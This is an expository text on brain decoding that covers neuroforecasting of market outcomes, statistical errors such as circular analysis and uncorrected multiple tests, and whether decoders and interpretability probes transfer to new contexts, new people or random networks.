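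In *Brain activity forecasts video engagement in an internet attention market*, Tong, Acikalin and colleagues (2020) analysed scans of 36 people watching 32 YouTube videos, which they could skip after the first few seconds. Accumbens activity in the first four seconds correlated at 0.46 with how often people on YouTube watched each video. Activity in four brain regions explained 28% of the variation in this frequency, while the participants' own choices explained none. But participants' viewing time explained 35% of the variation in how much of each video the YouTube audience watched, while brain activity explained 16%. Behaviour, ratings and brain activity together explained 51%.

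The YouTube figures dated from before the scans, so this was not a forecast. However, few participants recognised any of the videos, and excluding those who did had no effect on the results.

### Why a brain might forecast better than a choice

To explain how part of the process behind a choice could forecast other people's choices better than the choice itself, Knutson and his collaborators divide a decision into stages. The first is a quick emotional response, in which they link excitement to the accumbens and anxiety to the insula. The medial prefrontal cortex then combines this response with the person's own circumstances, and the result drives the choice. Two people may find the same film exciting, but one doesn't fund it because her rent is due. The researchers suggest that the early response is more similar across people than the later considerations are.

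Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, put this as a sum. The value of option $o$ to person $i$ is

$$U_{io} = V_{ao} + V_{io}$$

where $V_{ao}$ is the shared part and $V_{io}$ is the personal part. Suppose four people compare two films, with shared values of 6 for film A and 4 for film B.

| Person | Personal part, A | Personal part, B | Total, A | Total, B | Choice |
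|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | −1 | 9 | 3 | A |
| 2 | −4 | +1 | 2 | 5 | B |
| 3 | −1 | +2 | 5 | 6 | B |
| 4 | +2 | −2 | 8 | 2 | A |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | |

The four people's choices split two against two, but averaging their totals recovers the shared values because the personal parts cancel. They cancel exactly only because the numbers are made up. If personal parts are independent and typically differ from zero by 3, the average over four people is off by about 1.5, and the average over 36 is off by about 0.5.

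Averaging can't be the whole explanation, since researchers can average choices too. With enough people, the share choosing A would also show that A is more popular. Brain activity can forecast better than choices only if its signal contains a larger share of $V_{ao}$ to begin with, or if the participants' personal parts don't cancel. Those parts could easily fail to cancel in a sample of students. If film B is about student debt and every participant values it 3 points more for that reason, the averages become 6 for A and 7 for B, however many students the researchers scan. A signal that carried only the shared part would still favour A.

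There is some evidence that the accumbens carries more of the shared part. In the 2025 paper, the consistency of responses across people was 0.44 for the accumbens and 0.27 for the medial prefrontal cortex in the crowdfunding experiment, and 0.41 and 0.20 in the video experiment. The accompanying test statistics imply that these figures describe the average response of the whole group. If a fraction $\rho$ of the variation in one person's response is shared, the consistency of an average over $n$ people is

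$$R = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With $R = 0.44$ and $n = 32$, $\rho$ is about 0.02, so roughly 2% of the variation in one person's accumbens response to the films was common to the group, compared with about 1% in the medial prefrontal cortex. The rest was a mix of personal reactions and scanner noise.

The evidence on timing is mixed. As the theory predicts, activity at the start of a clip in the video study forecast how often people watched it, while activity averaged over the whole clip did not. But Berns and Moore divided their song clips into five-second segments and found that activity during any one segment correlated with sales no better than activity over the full 15 seconds.

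The accumbens is also not always the region that forecasts best. Tong notes in *When Neural and Behavioral Forecasting Works* that studies disagree about whether the accumbens, the medial prefrontal cortex or the insula forecasts the market. One proposed explanation is that the best region depends on the market, because excitement matters for entertainment and anxiety matters for insurance. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test unless researchers predict which region will forecast best before they see the outcome.

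### Other people and other markets

Genevsky, Tong and Knutson reused scans from the crowdfunding and video experiments to test whether forecasts depend on whom researchers scan. They asked 2,956 people online to choose between the same films, and 992 others whether they would keep watching the same videos. They then divided each online group into quarters by how closely its members matched the scanned participants in age, education, employment and other characteristics.

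In the crowdfunding experiment, participants' choices forecast those of the most similar quarter, with a standardised coefficient of 0.44, but the coefficient for the least similar quarter was 0.28 and not significant. The coefficient for accumbens activity was 0.61 in the most similar quarter and 0.64 in the least similar. In the video experiment, accumbens activity again forecast both quarters about equally well, while participants' choices forecast neither. This is the pattern to expect if the accumbens signal mostly leaves out tastes peculiar to the participants.

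However, these "markets" were groups of paid online workers. Their preferences correlated at only 0.12 with the real outcomes on Kickstarter and 0.24 with those on YouTube, and neither correlation was significant. A small component shared by the workers' preferences and the real outcomes could help forecast both, but it would leave most of the variation in the real outcomes unexplained.

Shop sales provide a more realistic test. In *Predicting Sales of New Consumer Packaged Products*, Varga, Tusche and colleagues (2021) worked with a large German food retailer. They fitted models to the sales of 34 older products and used them to predict the sales of 17 newer ones. A model using brain scans had 28.6% less error than a simple forecast from the older products' average sales. It also did better than models using only market data, a customer survey or the scanned people's own purchase decisions.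 Combining all four kinds of data reduced the error by 38.6%. Unlike the survey sample, the scanned group was not representative of the retailer's customers, so this too suggests that brain data from an unrepresentative sample can be useful.

The benefit of brain scans seems to vary with the product and with who is deciding. Albuquerque, Tusche and colleagues (2026), also using data from a large retail chain, found that scans improved sales forecasts most for innovative products, but that surveys were better at predicting which products store managers would adopt.

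Even professionals may fail to act on useful signals in their own brains. In *Brain activity of professional investors signals future stock performance*, investors could not predict which stocks would do well, but their accumbens activity was higher for the stocks that later did.

### Few items and many places to look

Neuroforecasting studies often contain thousands of trials, but they forecast outcomes for only a few dozen items. With 32 videos, a correlation of 0.46 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.70. When Tong and colleagues used their models to sort videos into more and less frequently watched, the brain model got 22 of 32 right, five more than the model based on choices. Other studies are smaller still. One in Varga and colleagues' review compared three anti-smoking campaigns, which random guessing would rank correctly one time in six.

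Scanning more people doesn't solve this problem. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson estimated that 14 participants were enough for a significant forecast of the online groups' choices in the crowdfunding experiment, and 23 in the video experiment. But they got these numbers by resampling participants while keeping the same films and videos, so the estimates are little help in judging how well a forecast would work for new items.

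Testing many brain signals also makes a chance finding more likely. Tong and colleagues measured four regions during three periods of each video. If none of these 12 signals were related to the market and the tests were independent, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one would be significant at the usual 5% level. Tong and colleagues reply that they had predicted that the accumbens and insula would matter. The crowdfunding researchers likewise took the locations of their regions from earlier publications, and they repeated the result in a second study. But they chose some time points by looking for differences between funded and unfunded projects, which can inflate an effect.

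Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, is a better safeguard. Stallen, Borg and Knutson (2021), in *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics*, found in a first experiment that accumbens activity forecast the direction of stock prices and insula activity forecast their turning points. They report only the insula result as holding up in a preregistered replication with new people and new stocks.

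Selective publication is harder to rule out, because a failed forecast makes a dull paper and a company may prefer to keep it private. The Psychologist criticised a study of chocolate sales for not disclosing that one of its authors worked in industry. Pooling raw data makes researchers less dependent on the results each team chose to highlight, though it can't recover experiments that nobody made available. *Brain activity explains message effectiveness* (Scholz, Chan and colleagues, 2025) pooled 16 fMRI datasets covering 572 people and 739 persuasive messages. According to PsyPost's *Neuroimaging data reveals a common currency for effective communication*, activity linked to thinking about other people's minds predicted a message's success in the wider population, even after the researchers accounted for participants' survey answers. This supports neuroforecasting in general, but also suggests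 that quick excitement is not the only response people share.

### A forecast about the crowd

Together, the studies make it likely that a group's brain activity contains some information about a market that the group's own choices do not. A company can use this information without knowing how the brain produces it, because it can eventually check the forecasts against sales. It has less reason to trust the forecasts in a new kind of market, since nobody has established which part of the brain response generalizes across markets.

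The forecasts don't show what any one person wants. In the example with two films, the average correctly puts A ahead of B for the population, but persons 2 and 3 both prefer B. Averaging works by discarding the personal part of each response, which an observer would need in order to know how one person's wishes differ from everyone else's.

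## Statistical errors that make decoders look better than they are

A brain scan typically contains about 100,000 voxels, and a researcher can measure each one at many moments. Among so many measurements, some will match almost any variable by chance. Most people who decode brains search for the best match, so they can easily mistake a chance match for a discovery.

### Choosing and measuring on the same data

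Suppose a researcher scans 20 people, gives each an anxiety questionnaire, and correlates the scores with activity in each of 1,000 voxels that contain only random noise. With 20 people, about 1% of chance correlations are above 0.56 or below -0.56. If she keeps only those, she will have about ten voxels with an average correlation strength of about 0.61, although the true correlation in each is zero.

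Averaging the selected voxels that correlate positively with anxiety, of which there are about five, inflates the correlation further, to about 0.87. She picked these voxels because part of their noise happened to match the anxiety scores. Averaging preserves that shared part and partly cancels the rest. If she scanned 20 new people, she should expect activity in the same voxels to have a correlation of about zero with anxiety.

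Selecting data and then measuring an effect on the same data is called circular analysis, or "double dipping". Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) illustrated it in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*. They compared the temperature on Adak Island, Alaska, with the prices of 3,315 stocks over ten trading days and kept the stocks that correlated most strongly. The average correlation was −0.87, but it was a product of the selection and would not help an investor predict prices.

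They had become suspicious because many published correlations between brain activity and personality were higher than the measurements should allow. Noise in either measurement weakens a correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_A R_B}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, meaning how consistent each one's results are when it is repeated. Vul and colleagues took 0.8 as a generous figure for questionnaires and 0.7 for fMRI, which puts the ceiling at about 0.74 even if the true relation is perfect. They then asked researchers how they had calculated their correlations. Of the 53 papers they got answers for, 28 had used a circular analysis.

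Decoders are just as vulnerable. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) scanned people who were judging either whether an object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the data to select voxels that distinguished any two conditions, then trained a decoder on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The decoder identified both the task and the type of object with more than 90% accuracy, but it did about as well when they replaced the brain data with random numbers.

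Testing on separate runs did not prevent inflated accuracy, because the researchers had already used those runs to choose the voxels. When they chose voxels without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75%, which was still significant, but accuracy for the task fell to chance.

Picking the best region after the tests causes a milder version of the problem. The 71% accuracy for adding and subtracting was the highest among many small spheres of voxels. Even if each sphere was tested fairly, the highest accuracy was probably due partly to luck.

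Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one circular analysis in 57 of the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They don't conclude that all these papers were wrong, since a paper's main claim may not depend on the circular part and the distortion may be small.

### How much the error matters

Lieberman, Berkman and Wager replied to Vul and colleagues in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009). They argued that searching the whole brain for correlations is a valid way to find where a relation exists, and that researchers report a correlation's size only to describe what they found. In their simulation, noise alone rarely produced large correlations at typical sample sizes. They accepted that the published correlations were too high, but estimated that the average excess was only about 0.12.

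The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) has published slides that raise a related objection to a simulation by Vul and colleagues, which showed that pure noise can yield very high correlations. Each simulated experiment had 10 people with 10,000 voxels each. According to the slides, the simulation had 100 million independent data points, while a real experiment has about 10,000 because neighbouring voxels resemble each other. But the 100 million points are spread over 1,000 simulated experiments. Each had 100,000, which is ten times as many as a real one.

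In *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies of emotion"* (2009), Vul and colleagues agreed that a properly corrected search can show where a correlation exists. They disputed the claim that nobody took the sizes of the correlations seriously, quoting one paper that used a circular correlation to claim that brain activity explained nearly five times as much variation as a questionnaire did. They also noted that the studies reporting correlations of 0.8 had only 12 participants on average, and noise is more likely to mislead in small samples. Of the 78 correlations above their ceiling, 66 came from circular analyses.

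They knew of only one team that had reanalysed its data properly. Its correlation fell from about 0.81 to 0.56, which reduced the variation explained from 66% to 31%. One case isn't enough to estimate the typical size of the error, but it shows that the error can be large even when the effect is real.

Researchers can avoid this error by selecting voxels independently of the data they use to measure the effect. A researcher can choose a region from anatomy or from a different experiment, before looking at the variable she wants to predict. Or she can split the data, find the best voxels in one half and measure the effect in the other. In the made-up example, the ten surviving voxels would then show an average correlation near zero. Splitting the scanning runs of the same people doesn't show whether the result holds for other people, and Vul and colleagues acknowledged that a stricter test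 might have to split the people too.

### The dead salmon

Circular analysis exaggerates the size of an effect. Another error, running many tests without correcting for their number, can lead researchers to find an effect where there is none. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. A researcher who runs 1,000 tests on pure noise should therefore expect about 50 significant results.

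In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis without correction for multiple comparisons found voxels in the salmon that seemed to respond to the task.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. With 1,000 voxels and 20 people, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.78 to count as significant.

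Such a strict threshold prevents most false alarms, but it makes exaggeration worse. A voxel with a true correlation of 0.5 has only about a 2% chance of passing, and if it passes, its measured correlation must be above 0.78. So even a researcher who corrects properly needs new data to find out how strong the effect is.

### Why small samples exaggerate

The same thing happens across a whole literature when journals prefer significant results. With 20 people, a single correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant. If the true value is 0.2, about 13% of such studies will reach significance, and all of those will report a correlation more than twice the true value. With 500 people, a correlation of 0.09 is enough, so nearly every study will reach significance and their average will be about right.

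In Vul and colleagues' survey, smaller studies reported larger correlations, and this was almost as true of the studies that had avoided circular analysis. Larger samples suggest that the true correlations may be modest. *Using Simulations to Explore Sampling Distributions* (2025) cites a study of 884 people in which the strongest correlation between personality and brain activity at rest was 0.27. *Neurofunctional underpinnings of individual differences in visual episodic memory performance* drew thousands of random samples from a large group. In small samples, the correlation between brain activity and memory varied widely and sometimes changed sign. It became stable only in samples of more than about 500 people.

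These numbers apply to comparisons between people. A decoder trained on one person's brain can learn from hundreds of trials, so it doesn't need 500 participants. But those trials may contain much less information than they seem to.

### Neurons that drift

An action value is the reward an animal expects from a particular action, such as pressing the left lever. Many studies have reported neurons in the striatum that track action values. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) argues that the standard test for these neurons doesn't work.

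In the standard experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions. Each action's chance of reward stays the same for a block of trials and then changes. Researchers estimate the two action values on every trial from the animal's past choices and rewards. They call a neuron an action-value neuron if its firing correlates significantly with exactly one of the two values. About 10% of unrelated neurons should pass this test by chance.

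Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random and had nothing to do with the task. The test for action-value neurons classed 42% of them as encoding action values, the same share as for simulated neurons that really did. Passing the test was therefore no evidence that a neuron encoded action values. Real neurons from unrelated experiments also passed, including 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats. Studies of the striatum had reported that between 10% and 40% of neurons there encoded action values.

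The test fails because it treats every trial as new evidence. Action values change slowly as the animal learns, and a drifting neuron also changes slowly. Two slow curves often rise or fall together for a while by accident, and when they do, they agree on dozens of trials in a row. If $a$ and $b$ are the correlations between one trial and the next for the neuron and the value, and these correlations fade steadily over later trials, then $n$ trials are worth only about

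$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}$$

independent ones. With $a = b = 0.95$, a session of 174 trials, the average in the simulation, is worth about nine. Real spike counts are noisier than this, so the loss is usually smaller. Adding more blocks didn't help. The test treats the extra trials as independent too, so it accepts weaker correlations as significant, and the share of randomly drifting neurons that pass should even rise as trials are added.

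A neuron can also be closely involved in a choice without encoding action values. Some learning methods, like the "actor" described earlier, directly adjust the probability of choosing an action, without computing values. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons that encoded this probability, and 38% passed as action-value neurons. The probability of choosing left goes up with the value of left and down with the value of right, so these neurons should correlate with both. But the data are noisy, and it is a mistake to treat a correlation that misses significance as absent. If each correlation has a 40% chance of reaching significance, and the two are independent, both will reach it only 16% of the time. Exactly one will reach it 48% of the time, making the neuron look as if it encodes the value of a single action.

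To deal with drift, they proposed comparing each neuron's activity with the action values from its own session and with those from other days. A real action-value neuron should match the values from its own session better. When they applied this test to earlier recordings from rats' nucleus accumbens and a neighbouring region, the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%. However, the new test is less sensitive, and detected only 29% of the simulated neurons that did encode action values.

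Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) responded in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* by reanalysing their own recordings from 27 rats and three monkeys. They first simulated neurons that had no relation to value but whose activity was as similar from one trial to the next as that of the real neurons. A conventional test wrongly identified just over 10% of these as encoding value, where 5% would be expected. Four stricter tests identified about 5%. One was the comparison with other sessions, another used simulated sessions instead, and the other two scrambled each neuron's activity in a way that kept its slow fluctuations but changed when they happened.

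Shin and colleagues applied the four tests to the real rat neurons. Three detected more action-value neurons than expected by chance in seven of the eight brain areas, all except the dorsolateral striatum. The fourth, the comparison with other sessions, was harder to pass but still gave a positive result in several areas, including other parts of the striatum. The researchers think this comparison is too strict for their data, because the blocks followed a similar pattern every day, so action values from different sessions resembled each other.

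This addresses the worry about drift well. Their simulated neurons may have drifted less than real ones over tens of trials, but the scrambling tests don't depend on that simulation. The evidence on what the neurons encode is weaker. Many of the action-value neurons also tracked the sum of the two values or the difference between them, which is closely tied to the probability of choice. In any area, at most 23% tracked an action value alone. So the areas do carry information related to value, but few of their neurons fit the label "action-value".

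Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein recommend a different experiment to separate the possibilities. Researchers would vary the pair of reward probabilities randomly from trial to trial, use a colour to show which pair applies, and analyse only trials after the animal has learned the probabilities. A neuron would count as representing action value only if its activity tracked both the sum and the difference of the probabilities. In simulations, 32% of action-value neurons passed this test, compared with 5% of choice-probability neurons and 0.2% of neurons with drifting activity.

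### Probes on random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, an older language model. The researchers replaced all its weights with random numbers, which erased everything it had learned. They then fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for activations that correlated with whether the review was favourable. They found some when they did not correct for multiple tests. A probe trained on the activations also did better than guessing on sentences it had not seen.

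Correction would remove the correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss. The probe probably succeeds because a random network scrambles its input without destroying it. The word "terrible" still leaves a recognisable trace in the activations, and the probe can learn that this trace goes with bad reviews. The information is decodable, but the probe, rather than the network, maps words to sentiment.

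The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the particular sample or random starting point, or the researchers ran many tests without correction.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly, as when a linear probe looks for something that isn't arranged linearly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
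- A mismatch between measurement and claim: a researcher shows that a concept is decodable and reports that the network computes it.

The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest problem, because more data of the same kind can't solve it. In its example, two units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Switching off just one unit doesn't change the output, so a researcher can't tell whether the network works through A, B or both. She can test this by turning on one unit while the input is off. If turning on A alone turns on the output, B can't be the only unit that matters.

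For the random-network problem, the paper proposes a direct test. A researcher trains the same kind of probe on the real network and on $B$ copies with random weights, then counts the number $k$ of random copies on which the probe does at least as well as on the real one:

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

If 3 of 100 random copies match the real network, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get $p$ below 0.05 if none of them matches.

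In the paper's own tests, probes for sentiment did far better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but not significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers. In the third test, probes on a small model called Pythia predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the random copies kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly, and the difference was clearly significant by the last layers.

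A probe that fails this test may still be reading real information, but it provides no evidence that the trained layers produced that information. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the network itself has learned, though hardly at all to someone who only wants to sort film reviews.

### What a credible decoding claim needs

The most general safeguard is to run the whole analysis, including every choice of voxels, layers, time points and settings, on data that can't contain the signal. If the decoder still succeeds, the analysis is flawed. The fake data must share the real data's irrelevant regularities, though. Testing on independent random numbers can reveal circular selection, but it would have missed the problem with action-value neurons because those numbers don't drift. Shuffling the labels on the film reviews would not have revealed the problem with the random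 network either, because shuffling breaks the link between words and sentiment that the probe relied on.

A researcher should test her finished decoder once, on data that played no part in any of her choices, and report that accuracy. If she tests ten versions and reports the best, she has used the test data to choose the decoder. She should also say how many variables, regions and versions she tried, and give a margin of error based on the number of independent observations.

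Finally, the decoder should do better than obvious alternatives, such as predicting a choice from the previous choice. For a probe that is supposed to detect lies in a language model, the alternative may be predicting them from the wording of the prompt. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that more than 3,000 studies of brain networks in a decade may have presented known facts as new discoveries, because the researchers didn't check what those facts already explained.

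## Whether a decoder works in a new context or a new person

A decoder can pass every check described so far and still fail outside the experiment that produced it, because those checks mostly test whether it can predict more data of the same kind. How well it predicts other kinds of data is called transfer. Suppose a decoder has learned to tell whether a volunteer named Anna intends to add or subtract. Researchers could test it on new trials from the same afternoon, on Anna working out her share of a restaurant bill (a new context), on her brother (a new person), or on Anna a year later (a new time).

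Held-out trials test only whether a decoder works on new trials. They come from the same person, task and period as the training trials, so whatever accompanied the intention in training also accompanies it in the test. Suppose Anna pictures a minus sign on 90% of the trials on which she intends to subtract, and on 10% of the others. A decoder that detects only this picture will get 90% of held-out trials right. If she pictures no signs in the restaurant, the decoder will output "add" every time and do no better than guessing. Testing it on 10,000 held-out trials instead of 100 would measure its 90% accuracy more precisely but would not show that it fails in the restaurant.

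### Opening and placing, at breakfast and in the supermarket

Uithol and colleagues tested transfer to new contexts directly. Volunteers saw a photograph of a breakfast or supermarket scene with a sentence describing a situation, and imagined themselves in it. In one situation they had just poured a glass of milk and put the lid back on the carton, so the sensible action was to place it somewhere rather than open it. There were two reasons for opening the carton and two for placing it, and each occurred in both settings.

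After four seconds the screen went blank for six, and the researchers decoded the intention from brain activity during this delay. The options "open" and "place" then appeared on random sides of the screen, to rule out motor preparation. Volunteers chose the expected action on 93.6% of trials. The researchers excluded four of the 30 volunteers for making too many errors, leaving 26.

The researchers trained each decoder on four scanning runs, using trials with one context and one reason, and tested it on the fifth run. The test trials either had the same context and reason as the training trials or differed in one or both. To avoid circular analysis, they chose each volunteer's brain regions using only the other volunteers' data.

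| Region | Accuracy, same context and reason | Accuracy, new context | Bayes factor, new reason | Bayes factor, new context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parietal | 56.0% | 51.9% | 181 | 0.74 |
| Premotor | 56.2% | 51.6% | 30 | 0.45 |
| Prefrontal | 56.2% | 51.8% | 25 | 0.67 |
| Cerebellum | 54.3% | 49.8% | 16 | 0.74 |

With the same context and reason, accuracy was significantly above chance in all four regions. In a new context, it was not significantly above chance in any of them. That alone doesn't show that the information was absent, because a small experiment can easily miss a weak effect. A Bayes factor can provide evidence in either direction:

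$$BF = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{the region contains transferable information})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{it does not})}$$

A value of 181 means that the results were 181 times as likely if the region contained information that transfers, which is strong evidence for transfer across reasons. A value of 0.45 means that the results were about 2.2 times as likely if the region contained no such information. If someone thought both possibilities equally likely beforehand, the factors for a new context would raise their probability of no transfer from 50% to between 57% and 69%. Uithol and colleagues call evidence this weak "anecdotal".

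The experiment also had little chance of detecting partial transfer. In the three cortical regions, accuracy in a new context exceeded 50% by about 0.3 standard deviations. If that were the true effect, an experiment with 26 people would have less than a one in ten chance of meeting the study's strict threshold for significance.

There is somewhat better evidence that changing the context reduced accuracy. The effect of context was significant in the parietal cortex, the premotor cortex and the cerebellum, although only the cerebellum result would survive a Bonferroni correction for four regions. However, when both the context and the reason changed, parietal accuracy was 53.2%, with a Bayes factor of about 6 in favour of transfer. Changing the reason as well should not make transfer easier, so this may be noise, but the 51.9% could be noise too.

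### What a new context can do to a pattern

Context-dependent coding means that the brain encodes the same intention differently in different contexts. *Context-Dependence and Context-Invariance in the Neural Coding of Intentional Action* (Wisniewski, 2018) distinguishes a code's strength (how far apart the patterns for two intentions are) from its format (how the patterns are arranged). The difference matters for a decoder. In this made-up example, each pair of numbers gives the activity of two voxels. A decoder trained at breakfast has learned to answer "open" if voxel 1 is above 3.

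| Situation | Pattern for "open" | Pattern for "place" | Decoder's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | (4, 2) | (2, 2) | open, place |
| Supermarket, weaker code | (3.5, 2) | (2.5, 2) | open, place |
| Supermarket, higher baseline | (7, 2) | (5, 2) | open, open |
| Supermarket, different format | (2, 4) | (2, 2) | place, place |

A weaker code leaves the answers correct but makes them more vulnerable to noise. With the higher baseline, accuracy falls to 50%, although voxel 1 still separates the intentions perfectly (AUROC = 1). Researchers could fix this by moving the cut-off to the average of the supermarket trials, if they knew that the two intentions were equally common. The different format is harder to fix because, although the supermarket patterns contain just as much information as the breakfast ones, the decoder gives no weight to the voxel that carries it. Researchers would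 have to train a new decoder on supermarket trials with known intentions.

Wisniewski reviewed 11 earlier experiments on how context affects intentions. Eight found that the strength of the code changed with context. Only six tested whether a decoder trained in one context worked in another, and five of those found transfer in at least some brain regions. Results were inconsistent even for similar manipulations. Two experiments compared repeating a task with switching tasks, and only one found transfer. In an experiment that varied mental load, the code transferred in the lateral frontopolar cortex but not in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

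Most of these changes were also mild. For instance, people did the same task after either choosing it freely or following a cue. Wisniewski suggests that codes transfer better when a person can carry out the intention in much the same way in both contexts, as when brewing green tea or black tea. The brain might encode "make tea" differently for a teabag and for a Japanese tea ceremony. This would explain why codes transferred less well between breakfast and the supermarket than between free and cued choices. But there are too few experiments to test this idea, and they differ in many other ways.

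### Value across food, money and goods

If the brain values different goods, such as food and money, on a common scale, a decoder trained on the value of one should also work on the other. This is a stricter test than looking for overlapping activity, because separate groups of neurons for food and money in the same region would probably produce different patterns across its voxels.

*Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category during anticipation* cites two experiments in which patterns in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex predicted value or preferences across categories. In one, 13 people bid for snacks, sums of money, and goods such as books and DVDs. The researchers trained decoders to separate high bids from low ones in one category, then tested them on another. In one medial prefrontal region, the decoders worked for all six pairings of training and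 test categories. Lower down, in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, decoders could read only the value of food in one area and only the value of goods in another. So whether a value decoder transfers to a new category seems to depend on the brain region.

Participants in that experiment pressed no button when they bid zero, so the decoders might have detected the button press rather than the value. When the researchers left out the zero bids, the decoders still transferred, though the statistical evidence was weaker.

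In the other experiment, Gross, Woelbert and colleagues asked people to imagine the pleasure they would get from two kinds of item, and predicted their preferences for one kind from their brain activity while they imagined the other (*Value signals in the prefrontal cortex predict individual preferences across reward categories*). There is also some evidence of transfer across purposes. *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior* reports a shared prefrontal code for usefulness, the kind people would need to compare how useful a wooden chair is for burning with how useful a metal chair is as an anchor.

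However, both experiments on categories used only rewards, so the decoders may have learned salience rather than value, and salience would transfer from a snack to a banknote just as well. Transfer rules out only confounds that differ between the two contexts.

### From one brain to another

People's brains are similar at a coarse scale. Motor cortex is in roughly the same place in everyone, and software can line up two brains by their folds. But the voxel patterns that encode the same information differ from person to person, so decoder weights fitted to one person may be useless for another.

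According to *Hyperalignment* (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2020), people do share the relationships between patterns of brain activity. If one person's patterns for a dog and a wolf are similar to each other and very different from the pattern for a hammer, the same tends to be true in other people. Functional alignment uses these relationships to translate one person's patterns into another's.

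Suppose two voxels in Anna's brain respond (4, 0) to a hammer and (0, 2) to a dog, while the same two in her brother's brain respond (0, 4) and (2, 0). A decoder trained on Anna labels a pattern "hammer" if voxel 1 is more active, so it gets both of her brother's patterns wrong. But the distance between the hammer and dog patterns is about 4.5 in both brains, and swapping the brother's voxels makes his patterns match hers. Researchers can discover the swap by showing both people the same two pictures, and can then apply it to the brother's responses to pictures that only he saw.

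Real brains need weighted mixtures of many voxels. In the main version of Haxby and colleagues' method, each person's data form a matrix $B_i$, with a row for each moment of a film, say, and a column for each voxel. The method looks for the rotations $R_i$ (reflections are allowed too) that bring everyone's data as close as possible to the group average $M$:

$$\min_{R_1,\dots,R_N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert B_iR_i - M \rVert, \qquad M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} B_iR_i$$

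A rotation keeps all the distances between one person's patterns the same, so it cannot create a distinction that the person's brain did not contain.

Functional alignment can make a decoder much more accurate on a new person. In *Towards a common template for neural reinforcement of finger individuation*, decoders trained on other people identified fingers with 46.0% accuracy with anatomical alignment and 88.8% with functional alignment. Decoders trained on the person's own data reached 94.7%.

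### A language decoder that needed its own listener

In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues published a decoder that turns fMRI recordings into continuous text. According to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), three people each listened to 16 hours of stories in the scanner, and the team built a separate decoder for each person. On new stories, the decoders usually captured the gist but not the exact words. For example, when a participant heard that the speaker didn't have a driver's license yet, the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet".

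These decoders transferred surprisingly well to new contexts. Although researchers trained them only on heard stories, their output could identify which of five short stories a participant was imagining, and it roughly described the events in silent films. But a decoder trained on one person failed on another. Decoding also failed when a participant silently named animals or told herself a different story while listening.

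Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, showed that functional alignment could largely fix a decoder's failure on new people. They treated each of three participants in turn as the new person and the other two as references. They recorded brain activity while participants heard the same stories or watched the same silent films, then trained a linear model to predict activity in each voxel of a reference brain from the new person's voxels. They then fed the predicted activity to the decoder trained on the reference brain.

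When a decoder was aligned to a new person with 70 minutes of stories, the decoded text matched the meaning of a test story 9.2 standard deviations better than chance. With 70 minutes of silent films, the figure was 8.3. A decoder trained on 10 hours of the person's own data reached 15.3, so alignment reached more than half of that performance with about an eighth of the data. Aligned decoders also beat decoders trained from scratch on the same small amount of data. *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia* (Airhart, 2025) reports that the later journal version needed about an hour of silent films, and that participants could still make the results unusable by thinking of other things.

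Alignment works for other decoders too. *NeuroFusion* retrained only the person-specific layers of a model that reconstructs the images people see. With as little as a quarter of the usual data, the retrained model did about as well as models trained from scratch, or better. *Through their eyes* transferred image decoders between datasets from scanners with different magnetic field strengths, as long as the datasets had some images in common.

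More data from other people can help, but only to a point. Tang and Huth (2026), in *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*, used alignment to map which words each part of a new person's brain responds to. Adding reference participants improved the maps, but the second participant improved them more than the third did. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) found that collecting more data from each person improved decoding more than adding people did, at least with eight people and 13.5 hours of data each.

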